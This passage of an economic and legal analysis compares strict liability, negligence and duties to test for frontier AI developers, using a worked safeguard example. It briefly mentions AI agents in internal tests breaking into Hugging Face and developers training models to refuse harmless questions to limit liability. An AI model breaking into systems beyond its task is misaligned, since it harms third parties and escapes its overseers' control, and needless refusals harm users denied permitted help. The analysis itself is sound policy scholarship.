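| Test for $60m, then decide | loss of $60m | gain of $130m | loss of $12.5m |

A developer that can test for $20m should do so, because the expected result is $11.5m better than installing the safeguard without testing. A regulator that would need $60m to get the same answer would do better to require the safeguard without testing, and better still to make the developer run the $20m test. Whether the developer would test without an order depends on how much of the harm the liability rule makes it pay for.

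The case for the regulator is stronger if one answer applies to several models. Four developers testing four similar models separately would spend $80m, more than the regulator's $60m. They could instead share the result of a single $20m test, but competitors may be reluctant to do that.

These figures also assume that the test is always right. If it were wrong one time in five, whichever probability was true, the value of information would fall from $31.5m to $15.7m, and the $20m test would no longer be worthwhile. It would have to be right about 85% of the time to pay for itself. METR's three incompatible time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol are a reason not to assume that accuracy, though they don't give an error rate of this kind.

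### If nobody will state the 25%

Under Knightian uncertainty, nobody has good grounds for saying the chance is 25%, but some conclusions hold without that figure. Let q be the chance that the true probability of harm is 3%. Someone who cannot test should install the safeguard if q is above about 18.1% and leave it out if q is lower. The value of information is $190m × q below that point and $42m × (1 − q) above it, so it never exceeds about $34.4m.

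A $60m test is therefore not worthwhile at any value of q. The regulator can reject it without resolving the disagreement about q, although it still needs some view of q to decide whether to require the safeguard. A $20m test is worthwhile for every q between about 10.5% and 52.4%. Experts who put q at 15% and experts who put it at 50% would disagree about the likely result, but they should agree to run the test.

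If people will not give even a range, they need a rule that doesn't use probabilities. One such rule, which economists call minimax regret, is to choose the option whose largest possible mistake is smallest. Leaving the safeguard out could mean missing a net gain of $190m, and installing it could waste $42m. A $20m test leaves the decision-maker $20m short of the ideal choice whichever probability is true, so the rule selects testing. If the test costs $60m, the rule selects installing the safeguard untested. Both decisions are the same as when q is 25%.

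A more pessimistic rule considers only the worst case, a 3% probability of harm. Under this rule, the best choice is to install the safeguard at once, because the test would add $20m without changing the decision. Someone following the rule would never pay for the test, even if it were cheap and perfectly accurate. A regulator that adopted the rule might prevent the harm but would never learn whether the safeguard was necessary.

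### Benefits that the developer does not collect

Even a well-informed developer can make the wrong choice if it pays for all the harm from a model but receives only part of the benefit. This is Ramakrishnan's main objection to general strict liability. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Holding the developer liable for the theft might discourage it from offering lessons that help many other people. He expects the problem to be especially large for general-purpose models, whose benefits spread across many activities.

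One traditional reply is that an activity should stop if it cannot pay for the damage it causes. Ramakrishnan answers that a developer would make many smaller changes long before it left the market. If the developer had to pay whenever someone misused information about safe doses of a common medicine, it might train the model to refuse harmless questions too. He also points to vaccines as products that liability has probably driven from the market or made too scarce.

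Another reply is to subsidize the benefits. Calabresi and Hirschoff accepted that liability might eventually leave too few drug companies, but thought subsidies would be a far better remedy than denying liability. Shavell (2018) likewise argued in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that the right response in principle is strict liability combined with subsidies. Weil took the same view in his reply to van der Merwe and colleagues.

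Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy does not change the developer's choice about a particular capability. However much public money the developer receives, it can still save on damages by making the model refuse the question about medicine. Only a subsidy for particular services in particular circumstances would correct this. He thinks such a scheme is unlikely to pass and would take a lot of expertise to run. This is a strong practical argument against relying on subsidies, because officials would need much of the detailed knowledge whose absence made liability attractive.

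The size of the problem depends on the value of the uses a precaution blocks. Suppose the safeguard also blocks harmless uses worth $100m to people who pay the developer nothing for them. With a 25% chance of the 3% figure, installing it untested would cost society an expected $84m, while a developer that paid for all harm would still expect to gain $16m. If the developer tested first and installed the safeguard only at 3%, society would gain an expected $22.5m before the cost of the test, just enough to justify a $20m test. A cheap test would prevent much of the damage, but if the lost uses were worth more than $190m, the developer would choose wrongly even after learning the true probability.

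A legislature could limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens without human help. Ramakrishnan accepts that designing pathogens is different from sending emails efficiently, but he finds many cases in between, such as spotting weaknesses in complicated software. Defenders need that capability as much as attackers do, and releasing it could prevent more harm than it causes.

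He prefers negligence because judges can narrow a developer's duty where liability would suppress useful services. But the court would then have to make the calculation that Calabresi and Hirschoff wanted to spare it, and when nobody knows the hazards, the judge may know too little to do it well. His concern about suppressing useful services also applies less to harm during internal tests. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not serving customers, although the tests may have produced knowledge useful to others.

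### Overconfidence and hazards nobody has imagined

Calabresi and Hirschoff recognized that a liability rule may fail if psychological obstacles prevent a party from acting on the information it has. Overconfidence is one such obstacle, and it affects the decision to investigate as well as the decision to take care. If q is 25% but the developer believes it is 5%, the developer will value the test at only $9.5m. It will neither run the test nor install the safeguard, and society will lose the $27.5m expected gain from testing.

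Despite security alerts, OpenAI continued a cyber evaluation in June and restarted its evaluations in July. These decisions are consistent with overconfidence, but they may have been reasonable judgments that turned out badly.

If a developer is biased, someone else can order the investigation and have the developer carry it out. A regulator that puts q anywhere between 10.5% and 52.4% has good reason to require the $20m test, even though it could not run the test for that price itself. This uses the developer's cheaper access to the facts without relying on its opinion of the risk.

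Unawareness is harder to deal with, because nobody can assign a chance or a cost to an event that no one has imagined. A court can still ask who would be most likely to notice something unexpected, but that is not always the developer. Ramakrishnan observes that the maker of a narrow system, such as one that drives cars, has a limited range of misuses to foresee, while a general-purpose model can be misused in a vast number of ways. Deployers and victims may see some of these first. OpenAI and Anthropic did not search their own records for earlier breaches until the attack on Hugging Face prompted them to.

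## How much care firms take when probabilities are unknown

A developer that has not searched its records or run the $20m test still has to decide how much to spend on safety. In Shavell's accident model, it chooses its spending on care, x, to minimize x + p(x)h, where p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care and h is the harm an accident would cause. It adds care until another dollar reduces expected harm by only a dollar, which happens when −p′(x)h = 1. To find that point, it has to know p(x). Under Knightian uncertainty, it has several candidates for p(x) and no good grounds for choosing among them.

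In the safeguard example, the probability could be either 0.1% or 3%, and the safeguard would cut it to 0.02% or 0.6% respectively. The developer's choice depends on how seriously it takes the higher probability and on the liability rule.

### Weighting the best and worst cases

When people don't fully trust their own estimate, pessimists tend to act as if the worst case were more likely than the estimate implies, and optimists tend to act as if the best case were more likely.

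Economists describe this with three numbers. The first, q, is the developer's own estimate of the chance that the 3% figure is right. The second, δ, is its distrust of that estimate, from 0 (complete trust) to 1 (no trust). The third, α, is its pessimism, the share of δ that it assigns to the worst case. The developer then gives the 3% case a weight of a = δα + (1 − δ)q and the 0.1% case the rest. If q is 25% and δ is 40%, a complete optimist (α = 0) acts as if the 3% case had a 15% chance of being right, and a complete pessimist (α = 1) acts as if it had a 55% chance.

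Teitelbaum (2007), in *A Unilateral Accident Model Under Ambiguity*, applied this kind of weighting to accidents that only the injurer can prevent. He found that ambiguity generally makes an optimist less careful and a pessimist more careful, so neither strict liability nor negligence reliably produces the right amount of care. He also found that negligence is more robust to ambiguity, because the injurer only has to decide whether to meet the standard. Under strict liability it has to choose an exact level of care, and any distortion in its beliefs affects that choice.

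Experiments offer some evidence on whether to expect optimism or pessimism. *Ambiguity and Accident Law* (Chakravarty and Kelsey, 2016) reports that most participants avoid unknown probabilities, while a minority seek them out. Seeking them out is most common when people face losses and when the event is very unlikely, as in most serious accidents. These experiments studied individuals, and a company with a safety team and a board may behave differently.

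### The safeguard under each liability rule

Suppose the developer is strictly liable and expects to pay for any harm in full. Without the safeguard, its expected bill is $300m × a + $10m × (1 − a), or $10m + $290m × a. Installing the safeguard cuts this bill by 80%, which saves $8m + $232m × a. The saving exceeds the safeguard's $50m cost only if a is above about 18.1%, the same threshold as for any decision-maker who cannot test.

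Suppose the rule is negligence and everyone knows that courts will treat the safeguard as part of reasonable care. Installing it removes the whole bill instead of 80% of it. The developer installs the safeguard if $10m + $290m × a is more than $50m, which happens when the weight a exceeds only about 13.8%.

| Weight on the 3% case | Expected harm without the safeguard | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Developer that installs the $50m safeguard |
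|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $39m | $31.2m | $39m | Neither |
| 15% | $53.5m | $42.8m | $53.5m | Only under negligence |
| 25% | $82.5m | $66m | $82.5m | Both |

It therefore takes more optimism to make a developer leave out the safeguard under negligence than under strict liability. A completely optimistic developer with an estimate of 25% would leave it out under strict liability once δ rose above about 28%, but would keep complying with a negligence standard until δ reached about 45%.

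Whether the extra compliance is desirable depends on the true chance. If it is 25%, the negligence standard corrects for the developer's optimism. If it is 15%, the safeguard costs $50m but prevents only $42.8m of expected harm. The developer would then adopt it under negligence, but would rightly skip it under strict liability.

Pessimism leads to the opposite error, too much care. A strictly liable developer whose 10% estimate is correct, with a δ of 30% and an α of 50%, acts as if the chance were 22%. It installs the safeguard and wastes an expected $18.8m. Under negligence, a court with the right figure would not require the safeguard, and the developer would leave it out. Chakravarty and Kelsey point out that too much care can also lead firms to abandon projects that would have benefited society.

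### How far negligence withstands optimism

Chakravarty and Kelsey extended Teitelbaum's analysis to accidents that the victim can also help to prevent. Under strict liability, victims who expect full compensation take no care. Injurers take too much care if their pessimism, α, is greater than the probability of an accident, and too little if it is smaller. When accidents are rare, even slight pessimism therefore leads them to take too much care. Under negligence, injurers meet the standard unless they are both very optimistic and very distrustful of their own estimates.

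Chakravarty and Kelsey illustrate this with an accident that has a one-in-four probability. Even a completely optimistic firm meets the standard until δ passes 94%, when it has almost no confidence in its own estimate. At a probability of one in two, the limit is still 87%. They conclude that failures to meet the standard for this reason are unlikely to matter in practice.

The limit of 45% in the safeguard example is much lower, mainly because the safeguard is expensive. In their one-in-four case, meeting the standard costs a sixteenth of the harm that the injurer would expect if nobody took care. With an estimate of 25%, the safeguard costs about 60% of the corresponding expected harm. Negligence therefore remains effective under greater optimism if courts require cheap precautions, such as checking whether a test environment has an internet connection, than if they require expensive ones.

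Victims' behaviour also lends some support to Chakravarty and Kelsey's result. Victims stop taking care once the injurer falls below the standard, because they can then recover their losses. This makes accidents worse and increases the damages the careless injurer owes. People outside an AI developer can rarely see whether it has met a standard, so they are unlikely to respond in this way. Chakravarty and Kelsey add that the robustness of negligence depends on the particular weighting they chose and does not hold in another widely used model of ambiguity.

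Chakravarty and Kelsey put the extra weight on outcomes instead of on candidate probabilities, so the worst case is that the accident happens. They assume that care makes accidents smaller, since people who don't know the probability of an accident can hardly know how care changes it. They expect most of their results to hold if care instead makes accidents less likely, but one does not carry over to the safeguard.

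The safeguard does not reduce the $10bn harm, so a strictly liable developer would owe $10bn in the worst outcome with or without it. Fear of that outcome therefore gives the developer no reason to install the safeguard. With an estimate of 25%, it expects to save only $66m × (1 − δ), and it leaves the safeguard out once δ exceeds about 24%, however pessimistic it is. Under negligence, compliance removes the $10bn liability even in the worst outcome, so an α of 0.5% is enough to make the developer comply at any level of distrust. On this reading, negligence has a much larger advantage, which comes from pessimism as well as optimism.

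A negligence rule still doesn't cover what courts cannot check. Chakravarty and Kelsey give the example of the quality of the cement in an oil well. Similarly, an AI developer might install the required safeguard but then run far too many risky evaluations.

Chakravarty and Kelsey propose combining negligence with punitive damages. If the injurer has met the standard of care, the victim bears ordinary losses. When losses exceed a certain threshold, the injurer pays for the loss plus a fine, however careful it was. Pessimists give extra weight to the worst outcome, so the threat of the fine makes them take care even in ways that courts cannot observe. But the right fine depends on how pessimistic the injurer is, and the injurer must be able to pay it. Fines have little effect on optimists, for whom Chakravarty and Kelsey suggest uncertain rewards instead.

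### When strict liability does better

Teitelbaum treats the injurer's reaction to ambiguity as a distortion that the law should limit. Franzoni (2015), in *Optimal liability design under risk and ambiguity*, treats dislike of ambiguity as a reasonable response to unreliable estimates. On this view, it is a real burden, like worry about an uninsurable loss, and a liability rule can only determine who bears it, not remove it.

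In his model, people would pay a premium of ½θσ²h² to avoid an ambiguous loss, where θ measures their dislike of ambiguity, σ² is the variance of the probabilities they think possible, and h is the loss. Ordinary dislike of risk adds a similar term. Under negligence, victims bear this cost if the firm meets the standard of care, while under strict liability with full compensation, the firm bears it.

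Strict liability is better when the firm dislikes uncertainty less than the victims do, or can estimate the probability more precisely. Even if victims bear uncertainty better than the firm does, strict liability may still be preferable when courts can award less than full compensation, because the firm and the victims then share the burden. Franzoni finds that negligence is certain to do better only under stronger conditions, such as when victims hardly mind uncertainty.

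He suggests that large manufacturers may have better estimates and easier access to insurance than the people they injure. When nobody knows the hazards, a frontier developer has no better estimates than the people it might injure, and insurers may know no more than the developer does. The case for strict liability then rests mainly on the developer's greater tolerance for uncertainty.

*Liability law under scientific uncertainty* (Franzoni, 2017), the published version, concludes that negligence is better when harm falls on a very large number of people, however much they dislike uncertainty. The premium rises with the square of the loss, so a million people who each lose $10,000 bear a far smaller total premium than one party that loses $10bn. *Liability law and uncertainty spreading* (Franzoni, 2015) links the case for negligence to harms that strike many people together, such as those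 from a design defect. A flaw in a widely used model could cause this kind of harm.

This argument is weaker than it seems when a company has many shareholders, because they also divide the loss among themselves. It doesn't apply when a smaller number of people lose their lives or livelihoods. Franzoni's formula is also an approximation that works best for small losses, so it is less reliable for a $10bn catastrophe.

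Franzoni also writes in the published version that dislike of uncertainty justifies a higher standard of care only if the safest measures are also the most reliable. The safeguard meets this condition because it both lowers and narrows the range of possible probabilities, from 0.1–3% to 0.02–0.6%. But suppose a model has a known 1% chance of causing harm, and an untested training method is equally likely to reduce it to zero or raise it to 1.6%. The method lowers the average to 0.8% but introduces ambiguity, so victims who strongly dislike ambiguity might prefer the known 1%. Many proposed methods for making AI safe may be of this kind, because nobody has yet seen how they work on much more capable models.

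### When the developer and its victims disagree

Franzoni's earlier model assumes that firms and victims agree about the average probability of harm, but people who argue about frontier AI often disagree about it. In *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree* (Franzoni, 2024), the two sides hold different beliefs, both compatible with the evidence, and neither persuades the other. Under strict liability, the firm chooses precautions according to its own beliefs. He argues that under negligence, the standard of care should follow the victims' beliefs, because the victims bear the harm that precautions don't prevent.

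He finds that negligence is the better rule if the firm is more worried than the victims, and that strict liability with damages that exceed the harm is better if the firm is less worried. Victims who think an accident is likely put a high value on the promise of extra damages, while a firm that thinks an accident is unlikely expects the promise to cost little.

Suppose the developer gives the 3% case a weight of 5% and the public gives it 50%. The public expects the safeguard to prevent $124m of harm. Under strict liability, the developer expects the safeguard to save it only $19.6m in damages, so it leaves the safeguard out. A negligence standard doesn't help, because the developer expects to pay only $24.5m for ignoring the standard. Damages would have to be about 2.6 times the harm, or $25.5bn, before the developer installed the safeguard voluntarily.

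Franzoni assumes that both sides' beliefs are known and that neither side can manipulate them. But a court would find it hard to establish what a developer believed before release, since its public statements, internal messages and spending might all suggest different estimates. Franzoni also recognizes that very large punitive damages can lead a firm to spend more on precautions than any belief on either side could justify.

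### A court that knows no more than the firm

Negligence has an advantage in the safeguard example only if the court requires the safeguard. The Hand formula, which Weil criticizes in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, requires a precaution if the precaution's burden, B, is less than P × L, the probability of injury times the loss. If the precaution prevents only some accidents, P has to be the amount by which it reduces the probability of injury.

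In the safeguard example, the burden is $50m and P × L is either $8m or $240m, so the formula requires the safeguard only if the higher figure is right. A court that averages the two will require it only if it puts a weight of more than 18.1% on the 3% case, which is the same weight a strictly liable developer would need to adopt the safeguard. Negligence moves the task of judging the probability from the developer to a judge or juror.

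Small differences in that judgment have large effects. A developer that leaves out the safeguard will owe nothing if the court settles on 17%, because the court will not require the safeguard, but will have to pay for the whole $10bn if the court settles on 19%. The evidence about frontier models is not precise enough to distinguish between those two figures.

Chakravarty and Kelsey avoid this difficulty by assuming that the court faces no ambiguity. They suggest that the court may have information about similar past accidents, though they accept that there is a case for dropping the assumption. A court hearing the first case about a new kind of AI accident would have no such information.

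If courts underestimate the risk, negligence can do worse than strict liability. Suppose a developer puts a 50% weight on the 3% case but expects courts to put only 10% on it. Without the safeguard, the developer expects $155m of harm, but under negligence it expects to pay for none of it. Strict liability would make it install the safeguard. Strict liability therefore works better when developers are more worried than courts, and negligence works better when they are less worried.

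Even a court that would require the safeguard may not influence a developer that can't predict the ruling. *Confidence, Optimism, and Litigation* uses legal scholar Mark Geistfeld's term "legal ambiguity" for cases in which nobody can reliably estimate how a court will apply the law to known facts. Let s be the probability the developer assigns to a ruling that the safeguard was necessary. Under negligence, the safeguard then saves the developer s times its expected bill, compared with 80% of that bill under strict liability. If s is below 80%, strict liability gives the developer a stronger reason to install the safeguard. With a weight of 25% on the 3% case, the developer would ignore the negligence standard if s fell below about 61%.

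This comparison also applies to other precautions, if the firm can pay damages and meeting the standard removes all liability. Negligence gives the firm a stronger incentive to take a precaution when the chance that a court demands it is greater than the share of the harm it prevents. Negligence therefore works best for precautions that prevent only part of the harm but that courts are almost certain to demand. In a field without settled precedents or practices, developers may have few such precautions.

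*Uncertainty, Insurance and the Learned Hand Formula* argues that insurance provides much of the information courts need to apply the formula. An insurer with long experience of a hazard has to estimate its probability to set a premium, but an insurer that knows as little as everyone else cannot help the court much.

Courts could also count the costs that uncertainty imposes on victims. *Efficient liability law with costly insurance* notes that insurance often costs 30% to 40% more than the losses it is expected to cover, and argues that this justifies a higher standard of care. If victims had to pay 35% extra, the safeguard would be worth requiring at any weight on the 3% figure above about 12.5%, down from 18.1%. A developer would still ignore the requirement at weights below 13.8%. A court could go further and judge by the 3% figure alone, as a cautious licensing authority might, but it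 would then require the safeguard unless the evidence made the 0.1% figure certain.

### Outcomes missing from the model

All these calculations begin with a list of possible outcomes. A firm that distrusts its probabilities may give extra weight to the worst case, but only to the worst case on its list. However pessimistic the firm is, it gives no weight to an outcome nobody has imagined and takes no precautions against it. The Hand formula fails for the same reason, since the court has no probability (P) or loss (L) from before the accident to put into it.

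Franzoni limits his 2015 model to foreseeable harm and explicitly leaves out risks that science could not have revealed. Chakravarty and Kelsey leave unawareness to future research and think it might matter especially for injurers using new technology.

A firm could try to allow for unawareness by adding "something else" to the list. It might then keep money in reserve or monitor its systems more widely. But it can't use the models to work out how much to spend, because that depends on how far each precaution reduces the harm, and nobody can estimate that for a harm they can't describe. Before June 2026, OpenAI could have given any weight to an unspecified accident and still not have learned that it should watch an agent doing research on medical spending.

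In *Tort Liability and Unawareness*, Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum study what happens when people discover such a harm. They use a rule called reverse Bayesianism, under which a discovery leaves the relative likelihood of the older possibilities unchanged. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a known accident at 1% and of no accident at 99%, then discovers another kind of accident with a 2% chance. The original figures shrink to 0.98% and 97.02%, which keeps their ratio at 1 to 99.

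They argue that negligence has an important advantage over strict liability once somebody discovers a harm. When a court announces what reasonable care now requires, it tells other firms and possible victims about the new danger and how likely it is. Strict liability requires no such announcement. But the court can do this only after the harm is discovered, and it still has to find a probability on which to base the new standard.

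## Which liability rules make developers investigate before release

A court can tell firms about a new danger only after somebody has discovered it. The developer can usually discover it most cheaply, but whether it investigates depends on the liability rule. Some rules make a developer pay for harm from dangers it never investigated, while under others its ignorance is a defense.

### Shavell's model of finding out

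Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, studied a firm that does not know how dangerous its activity is but can pay a fixed amount to find out, for example by running more laboratory tests. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, formally modeled a similar problem in which an accident would do either small or large harm and the firm knows only the chance of each.

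A firm that doesn't investigate must choose one level of care, x, whether the harm is small or large. Its best choice minimizes x + p(x)h̄, where p(x) is the probability of an accident and h̄ is the average harm. A firm that investigates learns the actual harm, h, and can minimize x + p(x)h instead, spending less on care when the harm is small and more when it is large. This lowers its average cost, and the reduction is the value of the information.

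A strictly liable firm pays for its own care and for all the harm, so it saves as much by investigating as society does. Shavell concluded that such a firm investigates when it should and then takes the right amount of care. Strict liability also has a practical advantage for frontier AI, because the court does not need to know which tests were available, what they cost or what they would have revealed.

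Shavell found that negligence gives the same result if the court treats a failure to investigate as careless in itself, or expects the precautions that a sensibly informed firm would have taken. It doesn't if the court judges the firm's precautions by what the firm actually knew, or by what later turned out to be true.

### The safeguard example under three rules

In the safeguard example, the developer doesn't know the probability of harm, rather than its size, but the calculation is the same. There is again a 25% chance that the true probability is 3%. Under a negligence rule that excuses ignorance, the court requires the $50m safeguard only from a developer that had learned the probability was 3%. Under a negligence rule with a duty to test, a developer that skipped the $20m test pays for any harm, even if it installed the safeguard.

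| Developer's expected cost | Strict liability | Negligence that excuses ignorance | Negligence with a duty to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, then install the safeguard only at 3% | $55m | $32.5m | $32.5m |
| Install the safeguard without testing | $66.5m | $50m | $66.5m |
| Neither | $82.5m | nothing | $82.5m |

The strictly liable developer's $55m consists of $20m for the test, an average of $12.5m for the safeguard and $22.5m for the remaining harm. Testing is $11.5m cheaper than its next cheapest option.

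If the court excuses ignorance, the developer's cheapest option is not to test. Testing would cost $20m and might reveal a fact that obliges it to spend another $50m. If it doesn't test, it pays nothing, but other people bear $82.5m of expected harm and society is $27.5m worse off than if it had tested.

Under a duty to test, a developer can't use its ignorance of a hazard as an excuse. Testing costs the developer $32.5m, because victims bear the remaining $22.5m of harm if it has been careful. Any other choice costs the developer more than twice as much, so the duty gives it a stronger reason to test than strict liability does.

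The stronger incentive from a duty to test is useful when a developer is overconfident. A strictly liable developer runs the $20m test only if it puts the chance that the 3% figure is correct between about 10.5% and 52.4%. Under a duty to test, it runs the test if it puts that chance above about 4.2%. A developer under that duty that puts the chance at 5% would expect to pay $24.5m if it did nothing and $22.5m if it tested and complied.

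But the court then has to establish that a test existed and was worth its price, which it would not need to know under strict liability. If it mistakenly required a $50m test, the developer would run the test at a total cost of $62.5m rather than install the safeguard untested for $66.5m. Society would lose $18.5m, because the information from the test is worth only $31.5m.

Courts could most easily decide whether a developer should have run a check when the check was obvious and took little effort, like the one Anthropic and Irregular missed. They would find it much harder to decide whether a developer should have spent months looking for an ability nobody had seen in a model before.

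A court might also take a middle course and ask which precautions made sense given what little the developer knew. If there is a 25% chance that the 3% figure is correct, the safeguard makes sense even without a test, so a developer that hasn't run one has to spend $50m on the safeguard to avoid liability. It would then pay up to $37.5m for a test, although the information is worth $31.5m to society. The extra $6m arises because a developer that learns the 0.1% figure is correct can leave out the safeguard without paying for the additional harm, which falls on victims.

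At a 15% chance, the safeguard is not worth installing untested, so under the same rule the developer owes nothing and does not test, although testing would leave society $8.5m better off. A small change in what the court thinks the developer knew can therefore turn an incentive to investigate too much into no incentive to investigate.

### Tests that settle nothing

Shavell assumed that a firm that pays for information gets a conclusive answer, but METR did not get one for GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose the $20m test identifies the true probability only 60% of the time and otherwise reveals nothing. The test is then worth $18.9m, less than it costs. A strictly liable developer would therefore skip the test and install the safeguard, which is also the best choice for society.

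A duty to test works less well when a poor test can satisfy it. Suppose a developer can choose between two $20m tests, one that always identifies the true probability and one that never reveals anything. If the court accepts either test and excuses the developer for whatever it still doesn't know, the useless test costs the developer $20m in total and the useful one costs $32.5m. The developer will choose the useless test, and society will be worse off than with no duty at all.

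If a court treated a standard pre-release evaluation as sufficient, despite METR's warning about its limits, it would encourage developers to buy that evaluation instead of looking for something better. The duty to investigate therefore has to cover the quality of the investigation, and the judge needs some way to assess that quality.

Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus review several extensions of Shavell's model in *Regulation and responsible innovation*. In *Uncertain product risk, information acquisition, and product liability*, Friehe and Schulte (2017) considered firms that need official approval for their products and may fail to obtain definitive evidence. They found that a firm may investigate too little if it does not have to pay for all the harm, and may investigate too much whether it pays for all the harm or only part of it.

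In the safeguard example, a developer may expect to pay for half the harm, perhaps because many victims will never trace their losses to it. Doing nothing would then cost it $41.25m and testing would cost it $43.75m, so it does nothing. The conclusive $20m test becomes its cheapest choice only if it expects to pay for at least 54% of the harm.

If an official insists on the safeguard unless a test shows that the true probability is 0.1%, the same developer would pay up to $34.5m for a test, slightly more than the information is worth. If the official refused to approve any untested model, a developer with large profits at stake might pay even more, regardless of how much of the harm it had to pay for. Official approval can therefore correct a weak incentive to investigate, but it can also cause wasteful testing.

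A developer may also learn in stages. According to Figueroa and colleagues, Requate and others (2023) found that strict liability may be more efficient when firms can improve their knowledge over time. Suppose the developer can buy the $20m test in two halves, and the first half settles the question half the time. A strictly liable developer will stop once it knows the answer, so testing will cost $15m on average. A court that required the full test in every case would waste an average of $5m.

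Even strict liability may lead to the wrong level of care when firms learn by doing, according to Figueroa and colleagues' account of Baumann and Friehe (2016). One possible reason is that a firm's experience with a precaution also benefits its competitors. If a developer's safeguard shows other companies how to make their models safer, the developer pays for the safeguard but gets only part of its value.

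### What a developer may lose by looking

The calculations so far assume that the developer cares only about its average cost. Bajtelsmit and Thistle considered firms that dislike risk. Liability still gives such firms a reason to become informed if they are uninsured, but insured firms may prefer to remain ignorant under either strict liability or negligence, even if the information is free.

Suppose a strictly liable developer can buy full insurance at a premium equal to the expected harm. If it installs the safeguard without testing, it pays $50m for the safeguard and $16.5m for the insurance, a certain total of $66.5m. If it tests first, it will pay $130m if the probability is 3% and $30m if it is 0.1%. Testing first costs less on average, at $55m, but it exposes the developer to uncertainty about the total that it could avoid by not testing. If the developer would pay more than $11.5m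 to avoid that uncertainty, it will not test.

The result depends partly on what insurers can observe. In earlier work on negligence, Bajtelsmit and Thistle found that information is always valuable to a firm if insurers cannot tell whether it has investigated. They also note that insurers often renew policies every year and can charge more after losses, which restores some of the incentive. But their model assumes that the firm could pay for even the larger harm and that insurers know the odds, so it describes ordinary accidents better than an AI catastrophe.

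Developers that investigate may also lose their lead over competitors. In Figueroa and colleagues' model, a firm divides limited resources between building a product and studying the harm it might do. Moving resources to studying harm reduces the firm's chance of building a successful product. Figueroa and colleagues mention that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing resources to a team working on long-term risks, but disbanded the team without fulfilling the promise.

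A small risk of losing the market to a competitor can stop a developer from testing. Suppose a tested release would earn the developer $200m after the costs of any safeguard and all damages, but before the cost of the test. If the delay carried more than about a 6% chance of losing that $200m to a competitor, a strictly liable developer would skip the test and install the safeguard at once. Society may lose much less than $200m when one company replaces another, so the developer can have too strong a reason to hurry even if it pays for every injury.

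Figueroa and colleagues found that each competing firm investigates less than a monopolist would. Together, the firms may still learn more than a monopolist, because any one of them may discover the harm. This is more likely when luck largely determines who wins the market, since a firm then loses less by investigating.

Their model also includes a regulator that can act only after a product reaches the market. It can fine a firm once someone has proved the harm, and it may be able to ban a product without such proof. They conclude that the most efficient use of these powers removes the firm's reason to investigate. When the expected harm is not large, the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, so a firm that reveals the harm only exposes itself to a fine. When the expected harm is large, the regulator bans such products, but a firm that reveals the harm to avoid a ban faces a fine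 that takes all its profit.

To make firms investigate, the regulator would have to act less efficiently in some other way, such as by limiting fines when the expected harm is large. Strict liability avoids this conflict because the firm pays for the harm whether or not it knew about the hazard. The conflict may also be less severe for AI. Figueroa and colleagues mainly consider products that firms cannot easily modify, such as asbestos, although they also include social media platforms. A developer that finds a problem before release can sometimes retrain the model or restrict its use, and so profit from the discovery.

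### Hazards that no existing test could reveal

A duty to use available tests does not help if no test could have revealed the hazard. Courts must then decide whether to judge the firm by what people could have known when it sold the product or by what they know at trial. The legal scholar Omri Ben-Shahar examined this choice in *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?* (1998).

Suppose nobody has yet invented the test in the safeguard example, and there is a 10% chance that the true probability is 3%. The safeguard then costs more than the expected harm it would prevent. A court that considered only what was known at release would excuse a developer for leaving it out. A court that used hindsight would hold the developer liable if later evidence showed that the true probability had been 3%.

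Hindsight gives this developer a reason to pay for research that might produce a test, but not to install the safeguard, because the safeguard costs $50m and the developer's expected liability is $30m.

| Rule | Developer's expected cost with no test | Expected cost if it had a free, accurate test | Most it would pay for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence judged by knowledge at release | nothing | $5m | nothing |
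| Strict liability | $39m | $20m | $19m |
| Negligence judged with hindsight | $30m | $5m | $25m |

The test is worth $19m to society, and strict liability gives the developer the right incentive to invent it. A negligence rule judged by what was known at release gives the developer no incentive, because the test would leave it $5m worse off by possibly revealing that it needed the safeguard. A negligence rule judged in hindsight makes the test worth too much to the developer, because it doesn't have to pay the remaining damages if it learns the truth and complies.

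The New Jersey Supreme Court applied a form of hindsight liability in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982). Workers made ill by asbestos, or their survivors, had sued manufacturers for failing to warn them. The manufacturers argued that nobody could have known of the danger when the products were sold. The court rejected this defence, partly because making manufacturers pay for hazards they had failed to discover would encourage them to invest in safety research. It also thought that a trial about what scientists could have known decades earlier would be costly and confusing.

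Two years later, the same court largely confined *Beshada* to its own facts. *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984) concerned an antibiotic that had discolored a child's teeth. The court held that a drug manufacturer was responsible only for dangers it knew or should have known about when it distributed the drug. But the court required the manufacturer to prove that the information had not been available, and held the manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert in its field.

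The argument in *Beshada* that liability encourages safety research holds only for firms that expect courts to judge them with hindsight. An unexpected judgment cannot change research decisions that a manufacturer made decades earlier, though it may influence the next product. This favors announcing the rule for frontier AI in legislation. Weil likewise argues that the expectation of liability matters more than the awards, and wants legislatures to settle the rules before cases arise.

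*Feldman* has a different advantage because it requires the developer, which has the best access to the evidence, to prove that nobody could have discovered the hazard. But this encourages investigation only if courts ask what a thorough search would have found. If the developer can meet its burden by showing that nobody had looked, the burden makes little difference.

Neither approach helps developers choose the right precautions against a hazard nobody has imagined, so liability for such hazards may simply lead them to release fewer models.

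Liability for unknowable harm can also distort testing. Lee's *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk* examines harm that nobody can discover until it has affected some consumers. Under strict liability, the seller has a reason to test too much in secret, so that it can withdraw or repair a harmful product and make public detection less likely. It also has a reason to test too little, because a whistle-blower might reveal a bad result.

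### The development-risk defence in the European Union

The European Union's new law on defective products, Directive 2024/2853, makes a similar compromise on strict liability. It holds manufacturers liable without proof of carelessness and expressly covers software, and therefore AI systems. But it keeps the development-risk defence, which lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect.

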